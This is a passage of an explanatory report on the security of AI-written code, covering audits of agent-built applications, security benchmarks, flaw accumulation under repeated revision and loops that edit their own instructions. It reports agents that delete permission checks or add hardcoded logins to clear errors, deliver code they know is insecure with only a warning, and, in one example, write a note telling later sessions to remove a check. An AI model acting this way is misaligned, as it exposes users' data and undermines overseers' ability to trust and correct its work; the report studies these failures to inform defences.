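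That conclusion goes too far, because two releases can't show whether Claude helped or hurt. They average 3.78, against a historical mean of 7.59, but one extreme release, version 3.4.1, pulls the historical mean up. It contained nine commits and was assigned 102 bugs. It came out a day after version 3.4.0, and the method assigns most bugs to whichever release was newest at the time of the report. A commenter on logicprog's forum thread *Did Claude increase bugs in rsync?* pointed out that many of those bugs probably belong to 3.4.0. The median of the older releases, which one extreme value hardly affects, is 1.67, so version 3.4.3 had about four times the typical rate. Version 3.4.3 had also been out for only a few weeks, which left less time for bugs to be reported, although the publicity may have brought in extra reports.

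Several commenters offered a simpler explanation. AI tools had found more security holes, fixing them required more changes than usual, and more changes broke more things, whoever wrote them. Later events fit this explanation. Debian, which distributes rsync with its operating system, warns that version 3.5.0 fixes 33 vulnerabilities and deliberately changes several long-standing behaviours, some of which may break existing setups.

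The most promising check for rsync was a wider range of tests, because by Tridgell's account, review and a good deal of automated testing had missed the broken backups. Testers at Fedora, another distributor, missed them too, and its packager replied that nobody could test every possible use (Fedora, 2026). *rsync 3.4.4 released with regression fixes* reports that after repairing the damage in that version, Tridgell set up a mailing list for people willing to try 3.5.0 before its release. Those volunteers can run it on their own backups, including unusual setups that he would never think to test.

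## How secure is unread code, and do better models fix it?

Most live applications built almost entirely by agents contain security flaws that a stranger could exploit. The best models of September 2026 write much safer code than those of a year earlier, but on one demanding set of tasks, more than half of their working solutions leave the software open to attack.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) provide the best evidence about whole applications in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected thousands of applications and audited a random sample, so their results give a failure rate.

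### An audit of 200 live applications

Developers don't label their projects as vibe-coded, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for the traces that coding tools leave. Claude Code creates a settings folder, for example, and Lovable adds its name to a page's hidden metadata. The researchers found 74,800 projects with such traces. They removed tutorials, trivial projects and very large ones, which left 38,078. Then they kept only projects in which an agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications.

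The median application had 8,254 lines of code, and the median time between first and last commit was about eight days. About 96% were web applications. Of these, 984 were live on the internet, and the researchers chose 200 at random to audit.

Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, with different security instructions each time, and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. The researchers merged the many duplicates and dropped any flaw that an agent hadn't introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether a visitor's input could reach the faulty code and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. These checks left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers reviewed each one independently and kept it only if both thought it exploitable.

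The researchers' final count was 1,186 flaws across 200 applications. Of these applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one flaw, with a median of six among those affected. The researchers rated 65.77% of the flaws critical or high in severity. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information.

Broken access control, the kind of flaw behind the Lovable and Moltbook leaks, was the most common, with 339 flaws across 64% of the applications. Injection flaws, in which a program treats text from a visitor as instructions, affected 54%, and faulty checks on who is logged in affected 51.5%. Small applications had fewer flaws in total, but about four times as many per thousand lines as the largest ones.

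The audit probably didn't miss many flaws. Two security researchers who hadn't helped design it examined 20 of the applications without seeing its results, and found nothing it had overlooked. Because the sample was so small, this shows only that the miss rate is probably below 15%. The same method found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application.

The 91% figure includes applications whose only flaw was minor. "Live" means only that a site could be reached, and some of these sites may have had no users to harm. The number of serious flaws is more informative for someone deciding whether to trust such an application with real data. The 200 applications had 780 serious flaws, an average of nearly four each.

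### What causes the flaws

Deng and colleagues studied the code, comments and commit history behind each flaw and identified eight causes, which they call failure modes and group into three classes. Memory defects occur when an agent loses track of a security requirement as the project grows. Objective defects occur when it prioritises making the application work over keeping it secure. Knowledge defects occur when the agent or the user doesn't recognise what security requires.

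| Class | Failure mode | What happens | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place but not everywhere that needs it | 110 |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | The agent leaves a security task for later and never returns to it | 50 |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The design includes an unsafe shortcut so that the application is easy to demonstrate | 174 |
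| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent clears an error by weakening a protection | 100 |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The user's instructions ask for something unsafe, and the agent complies | 9 |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code relies on a function or property that doesn't exist | 13 |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that the application needs but nobody requested | 658 |
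| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent leaves a security step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 |

One application's login route is a clear case of a forgotten obligation. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
when a visitor submits the login form:
    email, password = form.email, form.password
    user = find_user(email)
    # TODO: check the password once the database stores passwords
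    log_in(user)
```

Programmers write "TODO" in a comment to mark unfinished work. When the agent wrote this route, the database had nowhere to store passwords, so the route had nothing to compare the visitor's password with. The agent noted the problem in a TODO comment and let everyone in for the time being. Nobody came back to it before the application went live.

The owner would see nothing wrong, because the site logs her in when she enters her email address and password. It would also log her in with the wrong password, but people trying out their own site seldom test that. Anyone who knows a user's email address can log in as that user. Submitting a wrong password would expose the flaw, and so would searching the code for "TODO". Even a reader with little security knowledge would probably understand the comment it finds.

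Several other causes leave similarly visible signs. In one application, the agent got around a login error by adding a second login with a fixed username and password written into the code. Similarly, the agent at the imaginary clinic deleted a permission check to clear an error. Another application stored secret access tokens in the visitor's browser after "encrypting" them with base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, with a comment that this was for a demo.

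Hidden security rules account for 55.5% of all the flaws and are much harder to spot. In one example, the code wrote a reply from another service into a web page without escaping it, a step that stops the browser from running any code in the reply. As with Lovable's missing database rules, a reviewer has to know that the step should be there, and many people who build software this way don't know that. They would therefore catch some of the flaws in the audit by reading the code, but probably not most.

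The counts for each cause are less certain than the total, because the researchers had the code but usually not the conversation that produced it. They found only nine flaws that came from insecure instructions, and they note that they could identify these only where the instruction survived in the project's files. In one such case, a guide told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each letter along the alphabet. Other users may have asked for unsafe features in prompts that nobody kept, and some of the resulting flaws could have been counted under hidden security rules instead.

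### Making the same requests again

To find out what would have prevented these flaws, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of them and recreated each project as it was before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent to rebuild the same feature and checked by hand whether the flaw came back. They repeated each case three times under each of eight configurations, for a total of 1,680 runs.

The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, with an ordinary harness and a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Each of the other configurations changed one thing from the baseline. None of the prompts mentioned the flaw.

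| Configuration | Runs that repeated the flaw, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Prompt also asks for code that is ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness includes a set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt also asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt also asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
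| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

The baseline figure doesn't mean that a quarter of new features will be insecure. The researchers chose these tasks because an agent had already failed at them, so they may be harder than usual. On the other hand, the results count only the original flaw or one like it, so a run still counted as a success if the agent avoided that flaw but introduced a different one.

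In 22% of the combinations of task and configuration, the three identical runs also didn't all give the same result. An owner who gets a safe login page today could make the same request tomorrow and get an unsafe one.

Asking for production-ready code, without giving any security advice, more than halved the rate. For hidden security rules, it fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The researchers class these flaws as knowledge defects, but the model evidently knew many of the rules and didn't apply them when the prompt was short. The agents' records also show that in 90 of the 434 runs that repeated a flaw (20.7%), the agent explicitly recognised the risk and still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. The researchers suggest that a harness should block a task from finishing while a known risk remains.

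The detailed prompt had the opposite effect. Based on the agents' records, the researchers believe that technical instructions made the agents follow the request more literally and use less of their own judgement about security. The instructions may also have steered the agents towards the design that had caused the flaw. Either way, a user who specifies technical details without understanding them may make the result less safe.

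Moving from Luna to Terra helped a good deal, but Terra and Sol differed by only one run in 210. Sol repeated fewer objective defects than Terra but slightly more of the other two classes. With only 70 tasks, the experiment can't rule out a modest difference between the two models in either direction. It suggests that a user who pays for the strongest model in a family shouldn't count on safer code.

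### Code that works and code that is secure

The replay experiment didn't score whether the new code worked, which matters because an agent can avoid a flaw by failing to build the feature. SusVibes, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models), scores both whether code works and whether it is secure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built it from security fixes in open-source Python projects.

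Each task starts from the version of the code before the fix, with the whole feature that contained the flaw removed. The agent receives the remaining code and a description of the feature that doesn't mention the flaw, and has to write the feature again. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the code avoids the original flaw. A solution counts as secure only if it passes both.

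One task, taken from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, is to write a function that checks passwords. The calculation this requires is deliberately slow. Some accounts have no usable password, and Django's own code runs a dummy calculation for these so that every login attempt takes about as long. The agent's version skipped the dummy calculation. An attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist, and then target those people. The function would still pass an ordinary test, because it gives the right answer every time.

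The current version of SusVibes has 186 tasks. The best of the 12 combinations of model and harness, Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, produced working code for 57.0% of them, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. Nearly four in five of the working solutions were therefore insecure, even though the prompts included a general reminder to think about security. An earlier version with 200 tasks gave similar results, with 61% working and 10.5% secure.

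More specific hints helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent exactly what kind of flaw to avoid, the share of tasks with secure code rose to 15.1%, but the share with working code fell to 55.4%. When they instead asked the agent to identify the likely risks before starting, the shares were 14.5% and 50.0%, respectively. Some solutions became secure, but others that had been both working and secure stopped working.

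This seems to conflict with the replay experiment, in which general security instructions more than halved the repeated flaws. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, and SusVibes gives no credit for a secure feature that doesn't work. Its tasks may also be harder, since they come from projects averaging 236,000 lines of code and many concern subtle flaws like the one in Django.

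The gap is smaller on some other benchmarks. In *SecRepoBench*, the model fills in a missing piece of a feature, with much of the surrounding code already there to guide it. With OpenAI's o3 model in the OpenHands harness, 76.4% of solutions worked and 53.5% both worked and were secure. About 70% of the working solutions were therefore secure, compared with about 20% for the best combination on SusVibes. How often working AI code is secure depends too much on the task for a single figure to describe it.

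### Newer models

The models in the SusVibes paper date from 2025. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has since tested newer models on the same tasks. The figures below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and, for the four most recent models, from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

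| Harness and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
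| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

In Claude Code, the share of working code that is secure has roughly tripled since Opus 4.6. Endor Labs' conclusion from earlier in 2026, that agents were getting better at writing code that works but not code that is safe, therefore no longer holds. However, 89 of the 156 working solutions from Fable 5.1, the best performer, still contained the original flaw.

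The improvement has been uneven. Endor Labs reported that from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's models gained about eight points on working code and only two on secure code. On the September figures, Sol's code is slightly less secure than GPT-5.4's. Astra then gained 14 points on both measures. This pattern helps explain why Deng and colleagues saw no benefit from a stronger model. Terra and Sol belong to the same generation, and the large gains on SusVibes came with new generations.

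Differences of a few points between models mean little, because the scores change with the harness and the scoring rules. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the original Fable 5 produced secure code for 29% of the tasks in the Cursor editor and 19.6% in Claude Code. In April, Endor Labs gave Opus 4.7 in Cursor 91.1% for working code and 22.9% for secure code, but its June table lists the same April run at 79.9% and 18.4%.

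The scores are harder to interpret because the tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the official fix during training and memorised it. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that Endor Labs looks for signs of memorisation and gives no credit for solutions it judges to be memorised. Opus 5 scores 46.4% for secure code when those solutions are counted, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 41.3%, but drops to 32.4% and falls behind Fable 5.1 when they are excluded.

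Excluding them makes sense for anyone building a new application, which has no published fix for a model to remember. But it may understate the models' ability, since they might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Endor Labs also leaves out a few tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the SusVibes paper.

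Veracode, which sells security-testing software, has found much less progress on simpler tasks. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, it asked more than 100 models to complete 80 short pieces of code, each of which could be written safely or unsafely. It then checked the results with static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it. The models wrote unsafe code 45% of the time, and newer and larger models did no better than the rest. When Veracode repeated the test in spring 2026, the average was almost unchanged, although some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, wrote safe code about 70% of the time.

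These results are less relevant to coding agents, because the models completed isolated snippets and couldn't explore a project or run tests. Veracode also looked for only four kinds of flaw. An average over many models, including small and cheap ones, can stay flat while the best models improve.

### Training for security

If models have often learned security rules but don't apply them, training might make them apply the rules more reliably. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) tried this. It first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a much smaller model, on SusVibes tasks for which both wrote working code. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security requirement or to test for it. It tended to stop once the feature worked.

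That comparison doesn't prove that planning makes code safer, because Sol is a stronger model in many ways. So the researchers trained one copy of the smaller model on 1,648 examples. Most were of writing code, but 95 showed how to work out the security requirements in advance and 110 showed how to write security tests. They trained another copy on a similar number of examples that involved only writing code. They then tested the models on AutoBaxBench, a benchmark in which agents build the server side of web applications from scratch. The copy that had also learned planning and testing produced secure code for 32.2% of the tasks, compared with 24.1% for the other copy and 18.5% for the model without this additional training.

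In a further stage of training, the model lost points if its code didn't work, gained half a point if the code worked but was insecure, and gained a full point if it worked and was secure. This raised the secure share to 33.9%. The working share rose from 33.7% for the untrained model to 51.0%.

Adding features to existing projects proved harder. On a benchmark built in the same way as SusVibes, the best method tested raised the secure share only from 13.3% to 15.3%. The model seldom produced secure code there, so reward-based training had little to reinforce. The best method instead gave one copy of the model hints about the flaw and trained another copy to respond in the same way without the hints.

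The training carried over to unfamiliar problems. Wang and colleagues selected 78 SusVibes tasks with kinds of flaw absent from the training data. The untrained model solved six of them securely, and the model trained with hints solved 15. The hint-trained model produced working code for 30 tasks, so half of its working solutions were still insecure. Security training also slightly improved the model's score on a general coding benchmark. It is unknown whether the same training would help the largest models as much, since they already plan and test for security more often.

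### How unread code compares with human code

None of these studies measured whether anybody had read the code. Deng and colleagues selected projects by who wrote the code, so a project would still pass their 90% threshold if its developer read every diff and told the agent what to correct. They argue that careful review is unlikely when an application takes only days to build, which is plausible, but they had no way to check. If some of the 200 developers did review the code, the applications that nobody read could be even less secure than the sample's average.

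The studies also don't show that unread code is worse than the code people would have written themselves. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of the applications in their sample, compared with 3.74% of web applications in general according to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security. They warn against comparing these numbers directly because the applications and methods were so different. Their combination of four AI audits, live attack attempts and human review would probably find many flaws in small websites built by hand, too, but nobody has run the same audit on a matched group of human-written applications.

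SusVibes can't make this comparison either, because every task comes from a feature that a human programmer first implemented insecurely, so the human version always fails the security test. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks didn't allow a fair comparison between people and agents because they didn't reproduce the situations in which people introduce flaws. Their benchmark reconstructs 105 such situations from C and C++ projects.

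CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared AI-assisted pull requests with human ones in its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025). The company found 1.57 times as many security issues overall in the AI-assisted pull requests, and 2.74 times as many cross-site scripting flaws, which result from missing escaping. People often quote the two figures as if they measured the same thing.

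Even that figure needs care, because CodeRabbit's own tool found the issues and nobody confirmed that each one was exploitable. The sample was 320 AI-assisted and 150 human pull requests from open-source projects, and the two groups weren't doing the same tasks. CodeRabbit counted a pull request as human if it showed no sign of AI, so some of the "human" code may have come from a model. Because these were pull requests, a human probably reviewed many of them before anyone used the code.

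CodeRabbit, Veracode and Endor Labs all sell products that become more attractive if AI code looks dangerous. This doesn't make their results wrong. Endor Labs uses tasks from an academic benchmark, and it has reported large improvements that weaken the case for its own products. But a company can choose which flaws to look for and which number to put in the headline, so its results are more credible when independent researchers find something similar. The academic studies support the general finding that code can work and still be insecure, but not the 1.57 figure.

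Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar searches the CVE catalogue for flaws introduced by AI-written code. For each entry, the project finds the commit that fixed the flaw, traces the history back to the commit that introduced it, and checks that commit for signs of an AI tool. By late March 2026 it had traced 74 CVEs to AI-written code. Of these, six became public in January and 35 in March.

These are confirmed flaws in real software, but the count depends on AI tools leaving a signature. Claude Code normally adds a line naming Claude as co-author, which developers can remove, and code accepted from autocomplete suggestions usually has no mark. The project's researchers think the true number could be five to ten times higher. Flaws in most small vibe-coded sites never get a CVE entry, because the catalogue mainly covers software that other people install or build on. The rise since January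 could also come from growth in the amount of AI-written code, so it doesn't show that the code is getting less secure.

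## What happens to code that a model revises again and again?

Code that a model keeps revising tends to accumulate flaws, duplication and oversized functions, unless something in the loop removes them or rejects the changes that introduce them. The evidence is stronger for messy structure and broken behaviour than for security problems, because the best-known security experiment is small and used a model from 2024. Some loops improve code, usually when the agent gets a specific automatic check after each change.

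### An early experiment with GPT-4o

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of C and Java code for security-sensitive jobs, such as checking login tokens. Scanners and expert reviewers had found no flaws in the code. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o revise each piece over ten rounds, feeding each result back with a similar request. They used four kinds of request: make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or just make it better. This produced 400 versions, which they checked with scanners and by hand.

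The researchers counted 387 distinct flaws. Requests for features led to 158, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to 67 and requests for security to 38. Speed requests produced the most critical flaws, 37 compared with 29 for features. When they asked for better security, only 27% of rounds left the code with a net improvement, and most of those were among the first three. In later rounds the model introduced subtler mistakes, such as replacing standard encryption functions with its own.

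The paper's most quoted result is that critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds of revision. This figure is hard to interpret because the code started with no known flaws, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The baseline must be a later round, but the paper doesn't identify which one.

One of its case studies follows a piece of code that fetches records from a database, under vague requests such as "Please improve this code". The original used parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's input separate from the instructions to the database. For the imaginary clinic, the difference would look like this:

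```
run("select * from patients where name = ?", name)          # parameterised
run("select * from patients where name = '" + name + "'")   # not parameterised
```

The second line allows injection, because a visitor can type database instructions into the name field. The case study went as follows.

| Round | What the model did | The resulting weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simplified the queries | They were no longer parameterised |
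| 4 | Built queries by joining pieces of text | Input could act as instructions |
| 6 | Stored query results for reuse | The new code didn't check its input properly |
| 8 | Grouped database changes into transactions | Simultaneous requests could interfere with each other |
| 10 | Added a general layer for handling data | The layer had several injection flaws |

Each change sounds like an improvement, and someone who tried the program with ordinary names would probably notice nothing wrong.

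Shukla and colleagues recommend having a developer review the code between rounds and allowing no more than three rounds without review. That may be good advice, but no group of samples had human review, so the experiment can't show that review prevents the decay. It also used only ten samples and one model, GPT-4o, and newer models write safer code, as *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) confirms. Unlike a coding agent, GPT-4o only rewrote text on request.

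### Do the numbers fit together?

A total of 387 flaws in 400 versions works out to slightly less than one per version, but the paper reports averages of 2.1 flaws per sample in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

Both sets of figures can be right if the total counts each flaw once and the averages count it in every version that contains it. If "first rounds" means rounds 1 and 2, the averages add up to about 1,850 flaws, including repeats, so each distinct flaw would appear in nearly five versions on average. This reading is plausible, but the paper never explains how the researchers matched flaws between versions. A mistake that the model repeats when it rewrites a function could count as an old flaw or a new one.

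The averages also don't support the paper's claim that flaws accumulate faster in later rounds. The average rose by about 0.7 flaws per round from the early to the middle rounds, but only by about 0.4 per round from the middle to the late rounds.

### A simple model of accumulating flaws

A slowdown like this is what one would expect if each round removes some old flaws as well as adding new ones. Suppose a round adds *a* new flaws on average and removes a share *r* of those already there. If the code has *N* flaws now, the next version has:

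```
N_next = N - r*N + a
```

The count stops changing when removals equal additions, so that *rN* = *a* and *N* = *a*/*r*. For example, if *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, the count tends to 5. Code that starts with no flaws would have about 3.3 after ten rounds and 4.4 after twenty, so a ten-round experiment would end while the count was still rising.

Reviewers and scanners can change either number. All the figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

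| Arrangement | *a* | *r* | Count tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| A reviewer stops 40% of new flaws | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| A scan of the whole codebase doubles the share removed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

A reviewer who reads only the diffs lowers *a* but does little about flaws that are already in the code. To raise *r*, a person or a tool has to search the old code too.

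Scanners also miss some flaws. Suppose a scanner detects only one in five of the new flaws but blocks every one it detects. Then *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the count tends to 4, although the scanner's own report would show no flaws.

With *a* = 1.4 and *r* = 0.2, the model gives averages of 2.0, 4.6 and 6.0 for the three stages of the GPT-4o experiment, close to the reported figures. But it implies about 560 distinct flaws instead of 387, and three averages are too few to test it properly. It also assumes that *a* and *r* stay constant. If an LLM makes more mistakes as the code gets more complicated, *a* will rise and the count may never level off. Shukla and colleagues found that flaws and complexity tended to increase together, with a correlation of 0.64.

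### Specification drift

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment of the same kind. GPT-4o revised 24 small Python and Java programs, each with its own tests, in response to four kinds of request. This gave 96 chains of ten revisions. In 43.7% of the chains, the scanner Semgrep found more flaws at the end than at the beginning. The rate was 52.8% for requests to add features and 28.6% for explicit requests for better security. The rates for individual request types are best read as approximate, because none of them corresponds to a whole number of chains out of 24.

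The paper attributes the decay to specification drift. In every round, the model has to balance aims such as new features, speed, tidiness and security. If the security rules exist only as advice in a prompt, or as code that isn't marked as important, the program can move a little further from them each time.

For example, when asked to simplify some code, the model deleted a function called `validate_user_input`. The database queries were still parameterised, so the scanner found no new flaw, but nothing checked the input independently any more. In other cases, the model discarded error messages when asked for better performance, and created a route around the permission checks when asked for an administrator shortcut. The clinic's waiting list similarly disappeared when an agent removed what looked like duplicate code. Scanners look for known bad patterns, so they often can't detect that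 necessary code has been removed.

The proposed remedy turns protective code into something the model can't quietly remove. Before each revision, the system looks for functions and checks that seem important to security, such as those that stand between a visitor's input and the database, and records them as "anchors". It then accepts the model's revision only if:

- all the tests pass;
- the scanner finds no additional flaws;
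- the change stays within a size limit;
- the important anchors are still in place.

If a revision fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again. After too many failures, the system keeps the old version.

Chen and colleagues compared this with simpler protections. They used a small model, GPT-5-Nano, to revise the code and a separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, to look for security problems the scanner might miss.

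| Protection | Chains that ended with more of these problems |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 10.4% |
| Reject changes that fail tests | 22.9% |
| Reject changes with new scanner findings | 20.8% |
| Reject changes on either ground | 12.5% |
| Full system | 2.1% |

The paper suggests that scanning made matters worse because a clean scan led the model to make bigger changes. This explanation is speculative. The percentages imply about 20 chains out of 96 with the scanner and 12 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The full system's result, about 2 chains out of 96, is harder to attribute to chance.

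The full system completed only 77% of the requested revisions, so some of its safety came from leaving the code alone. But it still changed about 58,000 lines, compared with 72,000 without protection. The result also depends on a model's judgement of what counts as a security problem.

Results for serious flaws were less alarming in tests with other models. When the researchers counted only critical and high-severity findings, 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The average number of such findings hardly changed for any of the three models. These rates aren't comparable with the 43.7% for GPT-4o, which included minor flaws.

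### When scanner feedback helps

Repeated revision can improve code when the model uses a scanner's findings to decide what to fix. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a loop that did this for ten rounds and kept a revision only if it didn't lower a score that included the tests. The share of code samples with scanner warnings fell from 45.05% to 13.41%, while the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%.

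However, fewer warnings don't always mean safer code. According to the same review, studies that use a scanner as the only judge overstate security by 7 to 21 times. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, avoided this problem by judging security separately from the scanner that guided the model. Their system ran a scanner as the model wrote each line. When a warning appeared, the system removed the faulty code, gave the model an explanation and had it try again.

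Scanner feedback increased the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4% on tasks chosen because scanners tend to raise warnings on them. On another set of tasks, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so feedback could do little there.

Models also tended to follow incorrect scanner warnings. Some tasks required a server to accept connections from outside its own machine, which the scanner flags as a risk. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the required setting and broke the program, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. In a loop, tests should catch such mistakes if they cover the requirement.

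*Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that repeated repair works best on single files. On whole projects, later rounds often deal with the side effects of earlier repairs.

### Growing complexity and duplication

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents build on their own code. Each of its 36 problems starts with a small program and then adds requirements in stages. One starts with a tool for searching Python files, which later has to handle other programming languages and more complicated searches. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone will have to rework it later. Each stage starts a new session that inherits only the code, as in the Ralph loop.

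The benchmark measures structure in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity found in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so each extra `if` adds one. To calculate erosion, the benchmark weights each function by its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its length.

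Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of 10 or more grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240, partly by writing nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of one shared function. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. The score is low partly because each stage includes the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can count against every later stage.

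The researchers also measured 473 human-led projects. Average erosion was 0.34 in those projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. Agents added erosion about five times as fast per step, but the steps aren't equivalent, because a benchmark stage adds a substantial new requirement while a human commit may change a few lines.

Asking for cleaner code helped at the start, but it generally didn't stop the decline. With instructions to avoid wasteful code, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but so did the share of stages where it passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

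Specific feedback after each change worked much better. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave agents a list of the overly complex functions they had just changed. On SlopCodeBench problems, GPT-6 Luna's final erosion fell from 0.70 with a general reminder to almost zero with the list. Claude Haiku 5.5 needed little more than the reminder, which alone reduced its erosion by 0.38, to 0.05.

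Much of the improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones, which lowers the score without necessarily making the program simpler. When the researchers merged single-use functions back together, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the four models. Total branching in those models' code did fall by 14% to 21%, so part of the improvement was real. The feedback had no detectable effect on whether the code worked, though one analysis of SlopCodeBench suggests that adding feedback about test coverage may slightly reduce correctness.

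A loop can also make code worse by continuing after the useful work is done. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, asked agents ten times in a row to refactor code (reorganise it without changing what it does). Most of the improvement came in the first round. Later rounds added code and made its parts more dependent on one another, with little further gain in quality. All five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, kept editing, and some resumed after declaring that the code needed no more work. By design, the simulated user never said what to change, but an unattended loop with a standing instruction to "improve the code" would run under much the same conditions.

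### Does earlier AI code make later work harder?

Benchmarks built from the histories of real projects show that agents often break things over a long series of changes. In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents had up to 20 rounds to make a project's code behave like a later version. Most of the 20 models broke something that had worked before in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks. Newer models consistently scored higher than older ones from the same company.

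Results like these don't show whether agents struggle because the tasks are hard or because their own earlier code gets in the way. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these two causes. They took sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and gave agents each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from code containing the agent's own earlier changes. The agents never saw the tests used to evaluate their work.

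Over 1,996 such pairs, agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When the result also had to pass the tests for earlier changes, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. Most of the damage came from mistakes the agents had already made. In 68% of cases, the code they started from failed at least one earlier test, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. In the simple model's terms, *r* was close to zero for faults nobody had pointed out.

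When the agents' earlier code passed all the tests so far and hadn't already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared. Success was 2.7 points higher than with the developers' code, but that difference could be due to chance. This suggests that keeping old behaviour intact matters more to the next agent's success than tidy code does, at least at first. The study tested whether programs worked but not whether they were secure, and three changes may be too few for tangled code to become a serious obstacle.

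## What changes when a loop edits its own tools and instructions?

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, agents often inherited faulty code, but the harness and its instructions stayed the same. A self-modifying loop can change those too. A mistake in either can affect every program the loop works on afterwards, and tests of the old version may not be good evidence about the new one.

### Four things a loop can change

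At the imaginary clinic, an agent cleared a "permission denied" error by deleting the permission check behind it. That changed the product. Suppose the agent also recorded what it had done in `AGENT.md`, the file of notes that every later session reads:

```
  Run the tests before saving any change.
+ "Permission denied" on the appointments page came from an outdated check.
+ Remove this check wherever it causes the error.
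```

This note changes the loop's standing instructions. If an engineer restores the check, a later session may read the note and delete the check again. The agent could also edit its harness, for example to skip slow tests. Finally, a company could train the model on records of the agent's work, which would change its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

| What changes | Example | Where it happens |
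|---|---|---|
| The product | A new Cancel button | Every coding loop |
| Standing instructions and memory | A note about how to clear an error | Many commercial products |
| The harness | A new editing tool or a different stopping rule | A few products, but mostly research |
| The model, through training | New weights after practice at fixing bugs | Research, and AI companies' work on new models |

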